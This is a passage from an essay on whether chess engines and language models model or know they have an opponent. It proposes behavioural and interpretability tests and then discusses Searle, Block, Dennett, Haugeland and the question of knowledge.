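| Label "1200" | 62% | 44% |
| Label "2600" | 55% | 35% |

If the program used only the label, the two figures in each row would differ only by chance. The controller makes an average difference of 19 percentage points and the label 8, each with a standard error of about 3.5. The program therefore responds to how its opponent has played, and probably to the label as well.

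A program might also choose objectively inferior moves like B more often because it plays worse after watching a weak controller, much as Karvonen's network played worse after a series of terrible moves. To rule this out, the researcher should include positions in which the inferior move sets no trap, since a program trying to exploit a weak player has no reason to choose it there.

### Replacing the controller during a game

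A rule about recent mistakes could still explain everything in the table. The second test replaces the controller during a game, without notice and without changing the label. The program should then change its choices as evidence about the new controller accumulates.

Suppose a program may be playing either the hasty player, who finds 10% of refutations, or the careful one, who finds 80%. If it considers both equally likely and then sees three missed refutations, it should be 99% sure that it is playing the hasty one. If the careful player then takes over and finds every refutation, each success divides the odds on the hasty player by eight, by Bayes' rule. The program should still prefer B after two successes and switch to A after the third. If it had seen six misses before the change, it should switch only after the fifth success. A rule that considers only the last few replies would switch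 after the same number of successes in both cases.

A person might switch sooner, suspecting that someone else had sat down. A program that allows for this possibility should do the same, and if the hasty player returns later, it should recognise him faster than the first time. Andrews suggests giving subjects a chance to look for explanations when someone behaves oddly. After the change, the researcher could let the program choose between analysing the position more deeply and looking again at the player's earlier games.

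The main confound is a running average of move quality, which can produce much of the same behavior if the program has a suitable memory, whether programmed or learned in training. The program's position may also get worse when a stronger player takes over, and many programs play differently when they are losing. The comparison should therefore include games that reach similar positions without a change of player.

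### Equal strength, different mistakes

The third test rules out average strength as an explanation by comparing two controllers that find the same share of refutations. One is a planner that searches a few moves ahead. The other plays a strong engine's move with a fixed probability and otherwise picks a legal move at random. The test contains equal numbers of obvious and deep refutations. The planner finds 95% of the obvious ones and 15% of the deep ones, or 55% overall. The researcher adjusts the random mover's probability until it also finds 55% overall, and it finds 55% of each kind.

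With the values used before, A is worth 0.55 and B is worth 0.80 − 0.60*p*, where *p* is the chance that the opponent finds the refutation. Against the random mover, B is worth 0.47, so the program should play A. Against the planner, B is worth 0.23 when the refutation is obvious and 0.71 when it is deep. A program that represents the planner's limits should therefore play B only when the refutation is deep, while one that estimates only average strength would play A every time.

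A program could pass by keeping two error rates for each opponent, one for obvious replies and one for deep ones. To rule this out, the researcher can change the planner's aim. If the program knows that the planner now needs only a draw to win a match, it should expect the planner to accept repetitions it used to avoid, a change that couldn't be predicted from the old error rates. The program might still have learned from human games that players who need a draw repeat moves, so the new aim should be absent from its training games, such as keeping both bishops.

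### A trap for one player

For the fourth test, the researcher alters two equally strong engines. The first never considers backward knight moves by either side, and the second never considers long bishop moves. Some test positions contain a trap that depends on a backward knight move, and others a trap that depends on a long bishop move. If the opponent sees the trap, setting it is slightly worse than playing a safe move. The program should set knight traps for the first engine and bishop traps for the second.

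This pattern would rule out explanations based on a single estimate of strength or a general tendency to set traps. The main confound is reward, because the program may simply repeat a knight retreat that has won material against the first engine before. In the attacks on KataGo, for example, one attacker beat KataGo in nearly every game after long training, but it kept predicting KataGo's moves even when it played other programs.

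The earlier games should therefore contain no successful traps. The program would see only that the first engine never retreats its own knights, even when it loses a piece as a result, and would have to infer that the engine will also overlook a retreat by the other side. As with the bag experiment, the first few positions matter most, because after that the program can learn from its successes.

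### A false belief about a hidden piece

The fifth test uses Fog of War chess, the variant with hidden pieces that Obscuro plays. Black has seen a white rook defending a knight. The rook then leaves, out of Black's sight in one game and in view in the other. Both games now have the same position, and Black sees the same squares and pieces. White can safely leave the knight undefended only in the first game, where Black still believes that the rook protects it, so a program playing White should treat the two games differently.

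A program could pass with only a rule about which moves were visible, just as a chimpanzee could pass with only a rule about which way a rival was facing. Obscuro would probably pass too, although it has no model of the individual player.

We can rule out this explanation with a forgetful controller, which receives the same view as a normal player but discards anything it saw more than five moves ago. The program gets its first evidence of this when the controller moves a piece onto a square attacked by a bishop that the controller saw earlier. In the test, the controller has also forgotten the rook, so it will take the knight. White should therefore defend the knight, even though the forgetful controller is weaker than a normal one. If White were following a rule of taking more risks against weak players, it would leave the knight undefended.

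Povinelli and Vonk's bucket test also has an equivalent in chess. A researcher could mark some squares red and others blue, and let the program discover from its own side that it can't see pieces on red squares. Later, the marks would affect only its opponent's view. The test impresses many psychologists because the chimpanzee has to apply its own experience to somebody else. But many chess programs turn the board round and use the same calculation for both sides, so they might pass merely because whatever they learn about one side automatically applies to the other.

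### Changing only the opponent variable

All five tests so far rely on a program's choices. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* fitted models to choices in repeated rock–paper–scissors and concluded that leading language models maintain more sophisticated opponent models than people do. *Beyond Successful Play* cautions that a fitted model can describe a language model's choices without matching the computation that produced them.

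The sixth test therefore changes the program itself. The researcher trains a probe to read a property of the opponent from the program's activations, such as whether the opponent overlooks knight retreats. While the program considers a position, the researcher alters the activations to change the represented property, without changing the position or the earlier moves. The program should then predict different replies and set different traps. Its playing strength should stay the same, and so should its choices in positions where the property doesn't matter.

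The main confound is that the altered activations may represent something other than the opponent. Karvonen's skill vector changed how well the network itself played, so it was not a variable for the opponent alone. He checked that over 98% of the network's moves were still legal afterwards, which shows that he hadn't simply damaged it. Jiao and colleagues used randomly chosen features as a control. When they strengthened activity related to particular chess concepts in Maia-2, the network found the best move 42.7% of the time in the lowest rating band, up from 14.4%. When they strengthened the random features instead, the figure was only 16.3%.

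With language models, researchers can make a similar change in the prompt. *Beyond Successful Play* used a hide-and-seek game in which each side repeatedly chooses one of two options. The opponents were programs that updated explicit beliefs, so the researchers knew what each opponent expected at every turn. In 54 decisions by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, they replaced the model's estimate of the opponent's belief with the true belief. The share of choices that matched the best action rose from 66.7% to 96.3%. True beliefs also led to better choices than shuffled ones, so the content of the belief mattered. But the researchers note that a simple rule could have used the supplied number, and GPT-5.4's own estimates had been less accurate than a constant guess.

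An intervention ranks highest because it can distinguish Halina's two chains. If changing only the middle step changes the behaviour while the situation stays the same, the program isn't going directly from situation to behaviour. No psychologist can change what a chimpanzee believes about its rival without changing anything else. But an intervention alone doesn't show where the middle step came from. The Leela odds bots would pass a simple version of this test, since lowering the limit in search-contempt changes the replies they predict, but their developers set that limit.

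Povinelli and Vonk could also object that the variable may stand for a pattern in the opponent's behaviour rather than a belief of the opponent's. The best answer would be to find one variable that the program sets for itself from several kinds of evidence and uses in several kinds of decision. With the forgetful controller, this variable should change after different lapses of memory, and altering it should affect both the defence of the knight and any later attempt to hide a piece.

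### When a program fails

A program can represent its opponent and still have no reason to change its move. Suppose it correctly estimates that a weak controller finds the refutation of B 30% of the time and a strong one 40%, which makes B worth 0.62 against the first and 0.56 against the second. If the safe move, A, is worth 0.55, the program plays B against both, and the researcher sees no difference. If A were worth 0.60, the program would play B against the weak controller and A against the strong one. The test should include safe moves of many different values.

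The number of positions also matters. If the program takes the risk in 40% of 200 positions against one controller and 38% against the other, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −8 to 12 percentage points, so the result is consistent with a real difference of ten points.

Research on chimpanzees shows that a failed test can mislead. In 1996, Povinelli and Timothy Eddy reported that young chimpanzees begged from people who couldn't see them about as readily as from people who could. Halina explains that the animals had needed hundreds of training trials to learn to choose between two people. When other researchers presented one person at a time and compared how much the chimpanzees gestured, the animals were more sensitive to whether the person could see them.

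Language models can fail for similarly incidental reasons. GPT-4 correctly predicted its partner's alternating choices but used the prediction only when researchers made it predict before choosing. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found that changing the letters that stood for the actions affected the models' choices, but their internal estimates of an opponent's strategy stayed about as accurate. A researcher who looked only at the choices would have underestimated what the models had worked out about their opponents.

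A failure is more informative if the program has shown that it can use the relevant fact. Suppose it sets the right trap when told that the opponent overlooks knight retreats, but not when given twenty games in which the opponent overlooks them. It can act on the fact but probably didn't infer it from the games. A failed probe is weaker evidence, because the network may store the information in a form the probe can't read, as happened when researchers first looked for the board state in an Othello network.

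For plain minimax, we don't need 200 positions, because nothing in its rule can hold an estimate of who is playing.

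## If a program represents an opponent, does it know that there is one?

Even if a program passes all six tests, some philosophers would deny that it knows it has an opponent, because they think a program can't know anything. Others would say that passing the tests is most of what knowing involves.

### The chess room

The philosopher John Searle took the first view in *I Married a Computer*, a 1999 essay in The New York Review of Books about a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Searle compares Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the computer that beat him. Kasparov was consciously looking at a board, trying to find a move, and no doubt sometimes thinking about earlier matches and what defeat would mean. Deep Blue had symbols that its programmers used to represent pieces and moves. Searle writes that it would have made no difference to the machine if they had represented baseball plays or dance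 steps.

Searle then imagines a man in a locked room who doesn't know how to play chess. People pass him symbols, he looks them up in a rule book, and he passes back other symbols. The symbols represent chess positions and moves, but he doesn't know that. If the rule book is good enough, he wins, and people outside the room say that he understands chess. They are wrong, and Searle concludes that no computer understands chess merely by running a program.

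Alan Turing had already described something similar in 1948, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. He wrote about a chess program for a "paper machine", a set of instructions in ordinary language for a person to follow. That person doesn't need to know how to play chess, or even that the instructions have anything to do with a game.

Searle's argument is about understanding chess. Applied to opponents, it would run as follows:

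1. The man in the room carries out every step of the program.
2. He doesn't thereby come to know that he has an opponent.
3. A computer running the program has nothing relevant that the man lacks.
4. Therefore, a computer doesn't come to know that it has an opponent merely by running the program.

The second premise is hard to deny. The symbols keep arriving, so the man may guess that somebody is outside, but he can't learn this from the rule book.

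Kurzweil attacked the third premise in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He argued that the man is only the central processing unit, a small part of a system that also includes the program and billions of notes. Kurzweil understands English although none of his neurons do, and in the same way the system might understand what the man doesn't. Philosophers call this the *systems reply*. Searle answered that neither the man nor the whole computer has any way to get from the symbols to what they mean. He had earlier suggested letting the man memorize the rule book and do all the work in his head. The man would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand.

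Several critics think the man's ignorance would still be irrelevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Haugeland argued that the man would only be carrying out the processes that make up another mind, and David Cole compared the result to two people in one head. One might know that there is an opponent while the other knows only how to follow rules. The physicist Roger Penrose, however, finds it very implausible that a person's calculations could produce an understanding that never affects the person's own consciousness.

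A game from 1952 casts doubt on the step from the man's ignorance to the program's. Turing played Alick Glennie, a fellow computer scientist, by working out the moves of one of his chess programs by hand. He knew that Glennie was there, but we wouldn't credit the program with that knowledge. If the operator's knowledge doesn't belong to the program, it is unclear why his ignorance should. Searle could reply that Turing knew about Glennie from looking across the table, whereas the man in the room has only what the program gives him, which isn't enough for him to know that he has an opponent. This is a good reply if any knowledge the program produced would have to be the man's, but the systems reply denies that.

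Searle's chess room argument also leads to the same conclusion about programs that differ in how they treat an opponent. Suppose one rule book contains plain minimax, and another contains the program that weighs a hasty player against a careful one. Only the second keeps track of the other player. Following its rules, the man keeps a number on a card and changes it from 0.50 to 0.82 when the other side misses a refutation. Some of the moves he later passes out depend on that number, but he has no idea what the card is for.

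Searle would see no problem here, because he regards both books as rules for shuffling symbols. He thinks neural networks are no different, since a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a network can. But his argument applies to anything a program might be said to know. If it works, a program doesn't know where the black king is either. Someone who accepts it can still ask which programs represent an opponent in the weaker sense of keeping track of one, and whether what they track is an opponent only because we interpret it that way.

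### Chess or war?

Searle thinks a computer's symbols are about chess only because people interpret them that way. He calls such features *observer-relative* and contrasts them with *observer-independent* ones, such as mass. A piece of paper has its chemical properties whatever anyone thinks, but it is a dollar bill only because people treat it as one.

In *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978), Jerry Fodor imagines two programs, one that simulates the Six-Day War and one that plays chess. By coincidence, they become identical when a compiler translates them into machine code. A computer running either program goes through exactly the same steps, so nothing inside the computer can make its symbols stand for knights instead of tanks, or for an opponent instead of an enemy general. Dennett explains in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (1991) that Fodor's targets were AI in general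 and *procedural semantics* in particular, the theory that an expression's meaning lies in the procedures a computer runs when processing it.

Fodor's coincidence is very unlikely for a complete chess program, because a war would need something that corresponds to castling, capturing en passant and the fifty-move count. But smaller examples are easy to find, such as the minimax tree that works equally well for a chess position and for a choice between two concert venues. If the steps inside the computer fixed what its symbols meant, the coincidence would be impossible even for the simplest program.

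Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, asks whether we can describe an algorithm completely in terms of what happens inside the machine, or whether it needs a purpose in the world. Many philosophers think meaning depends on the outside world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hilary Putnam's example of a brain that has always been in a vat. It might think in something that sounds like English, but its word "vat" wouldn't refer to vats, because it has never had the right kind of contact with any. By the same reasoning, a computer whose inputs come from a chessboard and whose outputs move the pieces is playing chess, while the symbols in an identical computer connected to an army's radios would be about a war.

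This is a good answer to whether the symbols are about chess or war, but it doesn't settle whether they are about an opponent. When Anna moves her knight, she, her mouse and the board program all help cause the text that the engine receives. The engine is in causal contact with all three, so contact alone doesn't make anything inside it about Anna.

One way to decide is to change the links separately and see which changes affect the program's internal state. If Anna buys a new mouse, nothing relevant changes in any chess program. If a script takes over and sends the moves she would have sent, nothing changes in Stockfish either, so its states track moves. In the program that passed the six tests, the estimate changes when a careful player sits down at the hasty player's computer and changes back when the hasty player returns on another machine, so it tracks the player more closely than the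 equipment.

The program has only the hasty player's moves to go on, so a perfect imitator would still fool it. That doesn't show that the program never represented the hasty player. Anna's identical twin could fool her friends, and we don't conclude from this that their thoughts were never about her.

Searle was not persuaded by a similar proposal, to put the computer in a robot with cameras and arms. He argued that the man in the room would just receive more symbols, without knowing that they came from a camera. Likewise, the man in the chess room would receive Anna's slips of paper without knowing that they came from her. The fact that she wrote them matters if symbols get their meaning from their causes, even if he has never heard of her, but not if they get it from what he is aware of.

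### The right moves from a table

A program might be in contact with an opponent and respond in all the right ways, yet do so by looking up its answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every actual or possible situation even though only one of them is intelligent.

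Block describes a machine that can hold an hour-long conversation. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one side's answers are sensible. Each time a person types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and returns the next line. It answers as sensibly as anyone, but Block concludes that it has no intelligence at all.

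A chess version would need more than an endgame table, which gives the same move against everyone. It would need a separate entry for every series of replies, so that it could take risks after the opponent had missed several refutations and play safe after several good answers. With thirty replies available each time, a table covering twenty turns would need 30²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹, entries for the last turn alone. It would have to be far larger to use earlier games against the same player.

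This table would pass the five tests that rely on a program's choices if its author had prepared for the right situations. It would fail the sixth, which changes a variable inside the program, because it has no variable for how careful the opponent is. To make the table treat the opponent as careful, a researcher would have to rewrite an enormous number of separate entries.

Block claims only that some kinds of inner organization, including a giant list, rule out intelligence. He doesn't require a program to work like a human brain. He imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them, write for their journals and enjoy their movies. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours, as though an engineer had made a different choice at every step. Block says it would be crude chauvinism to decide that the Martians weren't intelligent after all.

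Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that the machine isn't intelligent but denies that its inner processes are the reason. He thinks the problem is its linguistic behaviour, because it only repeats what its programmers gave it, like a man who courts someone by reciting poetry that a friend whispers to him. On this account, the chess table outputs moves that its author chose beforehand. Any thought about an opponent was the author's, and the author was thinking of hasty players in general, without knowing about this one.

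Nobody could build either table, so they may tell us little about real programs, but they do show what to look for. A real network is much too small to store every case separately, so it has to use the same parts for many cases. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that some of the resulting structures are comparable to forms of human understanding. In the simplest form, a single internal feature connects the different ways one thing can appear. In a more demanding form, the network stops relying on memorized cases and finds a compact mechanism that covers them all.

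For a chess program, the first form might be a feature that becomes active after a missed fork, a forgotten rook or a careless recapture, and then affects several kinds of decision. The table has no such feature. But Beckmann and Queloz also emphasize that a language model often uses several mechanisms in parallel for the same task. A program might therefore set one trap because it represents what its opponent overlooks and another because of a simple rule about recent mistakes. It would then be using a model of its opponent for some moves and not for others. This would not persuade Searle, who would say that even a compact mechanism only shuffles symbols.

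### Belief as what predicts best

Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) discusses how we predict a system's behaviour, using a chess computer as its main example. We could try to predict the computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but both would take far too long. It is much easier to ask what a rational player would do with the computer's information and its goal of winning. Dennett calls this taking the *intentional stance*. He later argued that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour this way, and that belief requires nothing more.

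A program's beliefs don't have to be written anywhere in its code. Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was accurate and useful, although the program contained no such sentence or instruction. A program could likewise believe it has an opponent without containing a symbol that means "opponent".

Dennett's view therefore makes it easier for a program to have this belief than Searle's does. Even so, an ordinary engine doesn't seem to have it. To predict Stockfish's moves, we need to assume that it knows the position, wants the best result it can get, and expects strong replies. Assuming that it also believes somebody is playing against it doesn't improve our predictions, because it would choose the same move while analysing a game from 1900. Dennett's own standard therefore gives us no reason to attribute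 this belief, unlike the belief about the queen, which did improve people's predictions.

The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a similar condition in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1976). He considered it legitimate to say that a machine has a belief if this tells us the same thing about the machine as it would about a person. If we hear that a person believes she has an opponent, we expect her to wait for a reply, consider a draw offer, and perhaps set a trap when she is losing, but hearing the same about Stockfish tells us almost nothing about what it will do.

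Attributing this belief to a program would be useful if the program behaved differently when it had reason to think that nobody was there. For example, a trap worth setting in a game is pointless in analysis because nobody will fall into it. Suppose a program had no setting that told it whether it was playing or analysing. It set traps during games, stopped when it found signs that it was analysing an old game, and started again when those signs turned out to be misleading. The simplest way to predict its behaviour would be to say that it believed there was an opponent, then doubted it, then believed it again.

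Lc0 with a contempt setting is a less convincing case. We can say that it believes its opponent is 50 points weaker, but we could predict its moves just as well by saying that the user entered 50.

A language model is harder to classify, because the description that best predicts what it writes may not best predict its moves. Assuming that the model believes it has an opponent helps us predict that it will write "my opponent wants to trade queens", but may not help us predict which move it then plays.

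David Chalmers offers a cautious term for such cases in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). A system has a *quasi-belief* if we can interpret its behaviour as though it had the belief, whether or not it has a real one. His *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes the more ambitious goal of reading a system's beliefs, desires and estimates of probability from its internal workings and recording how they change. Finding the concept of an opponent in a network would not be enough to show that the network believes it has one, because someone solving a chess puzzle uses the same concept when she imagines Black's replies, without believing that anybody is playing Black.

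One objection to Dennett is that Block's tables ought to have beliefs by his standard, since they are as predictable as any person. He can answer that no such table could exist, and that a real system must be suitably organized to respond sensibly in so many situations. Dennett also rejected Searle's argument. In an earlier exchange in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that his essay "Fast Thinking" had shown all three of the argument's premises to be false when interpreted as the argument requires. One premise is that programs are purely formal. That is true of a program on paper, but a running program is a physical process that can respond to Anna's moves within seconds and make moves she must respond to.

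### Caring about the game

Haugeland defended AI against the chess room, but he also wrote in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. He developed the idea in essays collected in *Having Thought* (1998), where chess is a recurring example.

Haugeland starts from the fact that a piece of wood is a rook only under the rules of chess. Someone who sees it as a rook must therefore expect it to move as rooks do. If it seems to have moved diagonally, she has to insist that something is wrong, check whether she misremembered the position, and have the mistake corrected, rather than accept the move as one more fact about rooks. If this happened all the time and nobody could stop it, she would have to give up the game. In Haugeland's view, playing chess means being committed to its standards in this way, and only someone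 to whom the game matters can have that commitment.

If a program lacks this commitment, it isn't really playing, so it has no opponent. Unlike Searle's objection, this one would apply even to a program with genuine beliefs. Such a program might believe that it had an opponent, but the belief would be false.

An engine can hold the other side to the rules in a limited way. Under the XBoard protocol, for instance, engines answer an illegal move with an error message. But if a programming error made the engine list diagonal rook moves as legal, it would accept them and play them itself, and nothing in it would treat the result as a failure to play chess. A human player who discovered that she had been moving her rooks diagonally would be embarrassed and would probably want to replay the games.

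Still, a person can know that she has an opponent without caring about the game. A girl whose parents make her go to a chess club might be bored and not mind losing. She might not even object if the boy opposite moved his rook diagonally, because that might get her home sooner. She has no commitment to the standards of chess that afternoon, but she knows that the boy is trying to beat her and that he believes she is playing him.

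By the standards of philosophers of shared play, she may be a poor opponent or no real opponent at all, but she still correctly believes that the boy is playing in earnest. Similarly, even if Haugeland is right that the program isn't a player, it could correctly believe that someone is choosing White's moves to beat the side it moves for.

### A recorded game

A belief counts as knowledge only if it is true and has the right connection to the fact. Suppose a program believes, in whatever sense a program can, that somebody is choosing White's moves in answer to its own. In fact, a researcher is sending it the moves Anna played as White in a game last year. By chance, the program chooses every move that Anna's opponent chose, so Anna's recorded moves always fit as replies.

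During the game, the program builds a model of White as a player who attacks too early and overlooks retreats. This describes Anna accurately, and the program learned it from moves she made. But she finished the game a year ago, and nobody is answering the program's moves now. The program is right about how Anna plays, but it doesn't know that it has an opponent, because its belief that she is playing against it is false.

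Now suppose that Anna really is playing the program. Its moves reach her, but a fault prevents hers from reaching it, and the board program sends it the recorded moves instead. Anna happens to repeat last year's game move for move, so nobody notices. The program's belief that Anna is playing against it is now true, but only by luck, since the program would have received the same moves and formed the same belief if she had gone home.

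Edmund Gettier published two examples of this kind in 1963, and most philosophers agree that such beliefs aren't knowledge. Alvin Goldman proposed in 1967 that knowledge requires an appropriate causal chain from the fact to the belief. In the faulty game, nothing Anna does today influences the program. In an ordinary game, the program bases its belief on her replies, so the belief meets Goldman's condition.

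We normally say that a person who plays online knows she has an opponent, even though a recording could fool her. So the fact that a recording could fool a program doesn't by itself show that the program doesn't know in an ordinary game. How easily the player could have been wrong seems to matter. If a website secretly used recordings in half its games, a person who relied only on moves arriving wouldn't know she had an opponent, and neither would a program.

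A program can test whether White's moves come from a recording, because a recording can't react. Suppose that on ten occasions the program tosses a coin to choose between two equally good moves. The chance that all ten choices match the recorded game is at most 1 in 1,024. After a mismatch, the recorded moves will soon stop making sense and probably become illegal. If White's replies still make sense many moves later, a recording is a very poor explanation.

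The coin tosses don't rule out an engine or an enormous table, both of which would have an answer to every move. To find out whether there is a player, the program would need evidence that distinguishes a planner from a table, or somebody would have to tell it. A player who hears from an honest arbiter that her next opponent is waiting at board six knows that she has an opponent before either of them moves. A language model might learn this from a prompt if the writers of such prompts normally tell the truth. Lc0 can't learn it from the word `human`, however reliable the label is, because it only compares the field's contents with a list.

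### Does knowing require experience?

Kasparov was conscious of Deep Blue's moves, but as far as anyone can tell, Deep Blue wasn't conscious of anything. Searle later stated his conclusion in terms of consciousness as well as understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his original argument doesn't directly support this change, which depends on his later view that the two are closely connected. Stevan Harnad, who defends Searle's argument, also connects understanding with conscious feeling.

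The argument that knowledge requires consciousness is that a symbol has to mean something *to* someone. A road sign carries information about the next town, but the sign doesn't know where the town is, while a driver who reads it does. On this view, a program's representation of its opponent is like the writing on the sign unless it means something to a conscious subject.

Searle accepts that a person can know something without consciously thinking about it, and he allows that Kasparov probably had unconscious thoughts during the match. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he argues that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it is the sort of state that could become conscious. A sleeping player can therefore know that she faces Anna in the morning, because she could wake up and think about it. Similarly, a player can know that he has an opponent even when he is too absorbed in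 the position to think about her. A program that is never conscious couldn't have knowledge of this kind.

Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, explain the sleeping player differently. She knows the fact because she has stored it in a way that will guide her when she needs it. She will set her alarm, prepare an opening and go to the right board. If that is what makes it knowledge, it is unclear what the possibility of a conscious thought adds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who doesn't accept Searle's connection can hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness. Consciousness without understanding is also possible. A dog lying under the chess table is presumably conscious and can hear both players, but it does not understand that they are opponents.

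In *blindsight*, damage to the brain's visual cortex leaves people reporting that they see nothing in part of their visual field. When researchers ask them to guess where an object in that area is, some point to it far more often than they would by chance. A functionalist can say that they know where the object is without being aware of it. But the patients say they are guessing, and they usually don't act on the information until somebody asks them to. This might mean that knowledge requires awareness, or only that their information doesn't guide their actions as freely as knowledge normally does. If the second explanation is right, a program could still know that it has an opponent, provided its model of the opponent affected all its relevant choices.

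Searle compared a computer simulation of the mind to a simulation of the stomach, and said the simulated stomach will never digest a pizza. Kurzweil replied that a properly designed artificial stomach would digest one, and that he had in mind a machine that does what the brain does. Searle called "does what the brain does" ambiguous. He said his pocket calculator does what he does in the sense that it gets the right answers, but it has no conscious thoughts about arithmetic.

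For some activities, however, simulating the activity is a way of doing it. Two people who simulate a game of chess by moving pictures of pieces around a screen have played a game of chess. Keeping track of an opponent and choosing moves accordingly seems to be this kind of activity, since a program that simulated it perfectly would be doing it. Conscious experience may be more like digestion, which a program can simulate without digesting anything. Whether a program could know that it has an opponent then depends on whether knowing is more like keeping track of an opponent or more like conscious experience.

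If knowing does require experience, no experiment on a program's moves can establish that it knows. Searle accepts that he can't prove that a computer isn't conscious, just as he can't for a chair, though he considers a conscious computer out of the question on biological grounds. Kurzweil thinks that no objective measurement can detect subjective experience. A program's own statements don't help much either. Searle points out that he can already make his computer print "I am conscious", and a language model can draw on the many descriptions in its training text of how it feels to face a strong opponent.

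The player who found out after the game that nobody had been playing Black felt cheated. A program that learned the same thing might delete its model of the opponent, stop setting traps and treat the rest of the session as analysis, without feeling anything. But the player felt cheated because he had learned that there was no opponent. His knowledge came before the feeling, and it isn't obvious that he needed the feeling in order to know.
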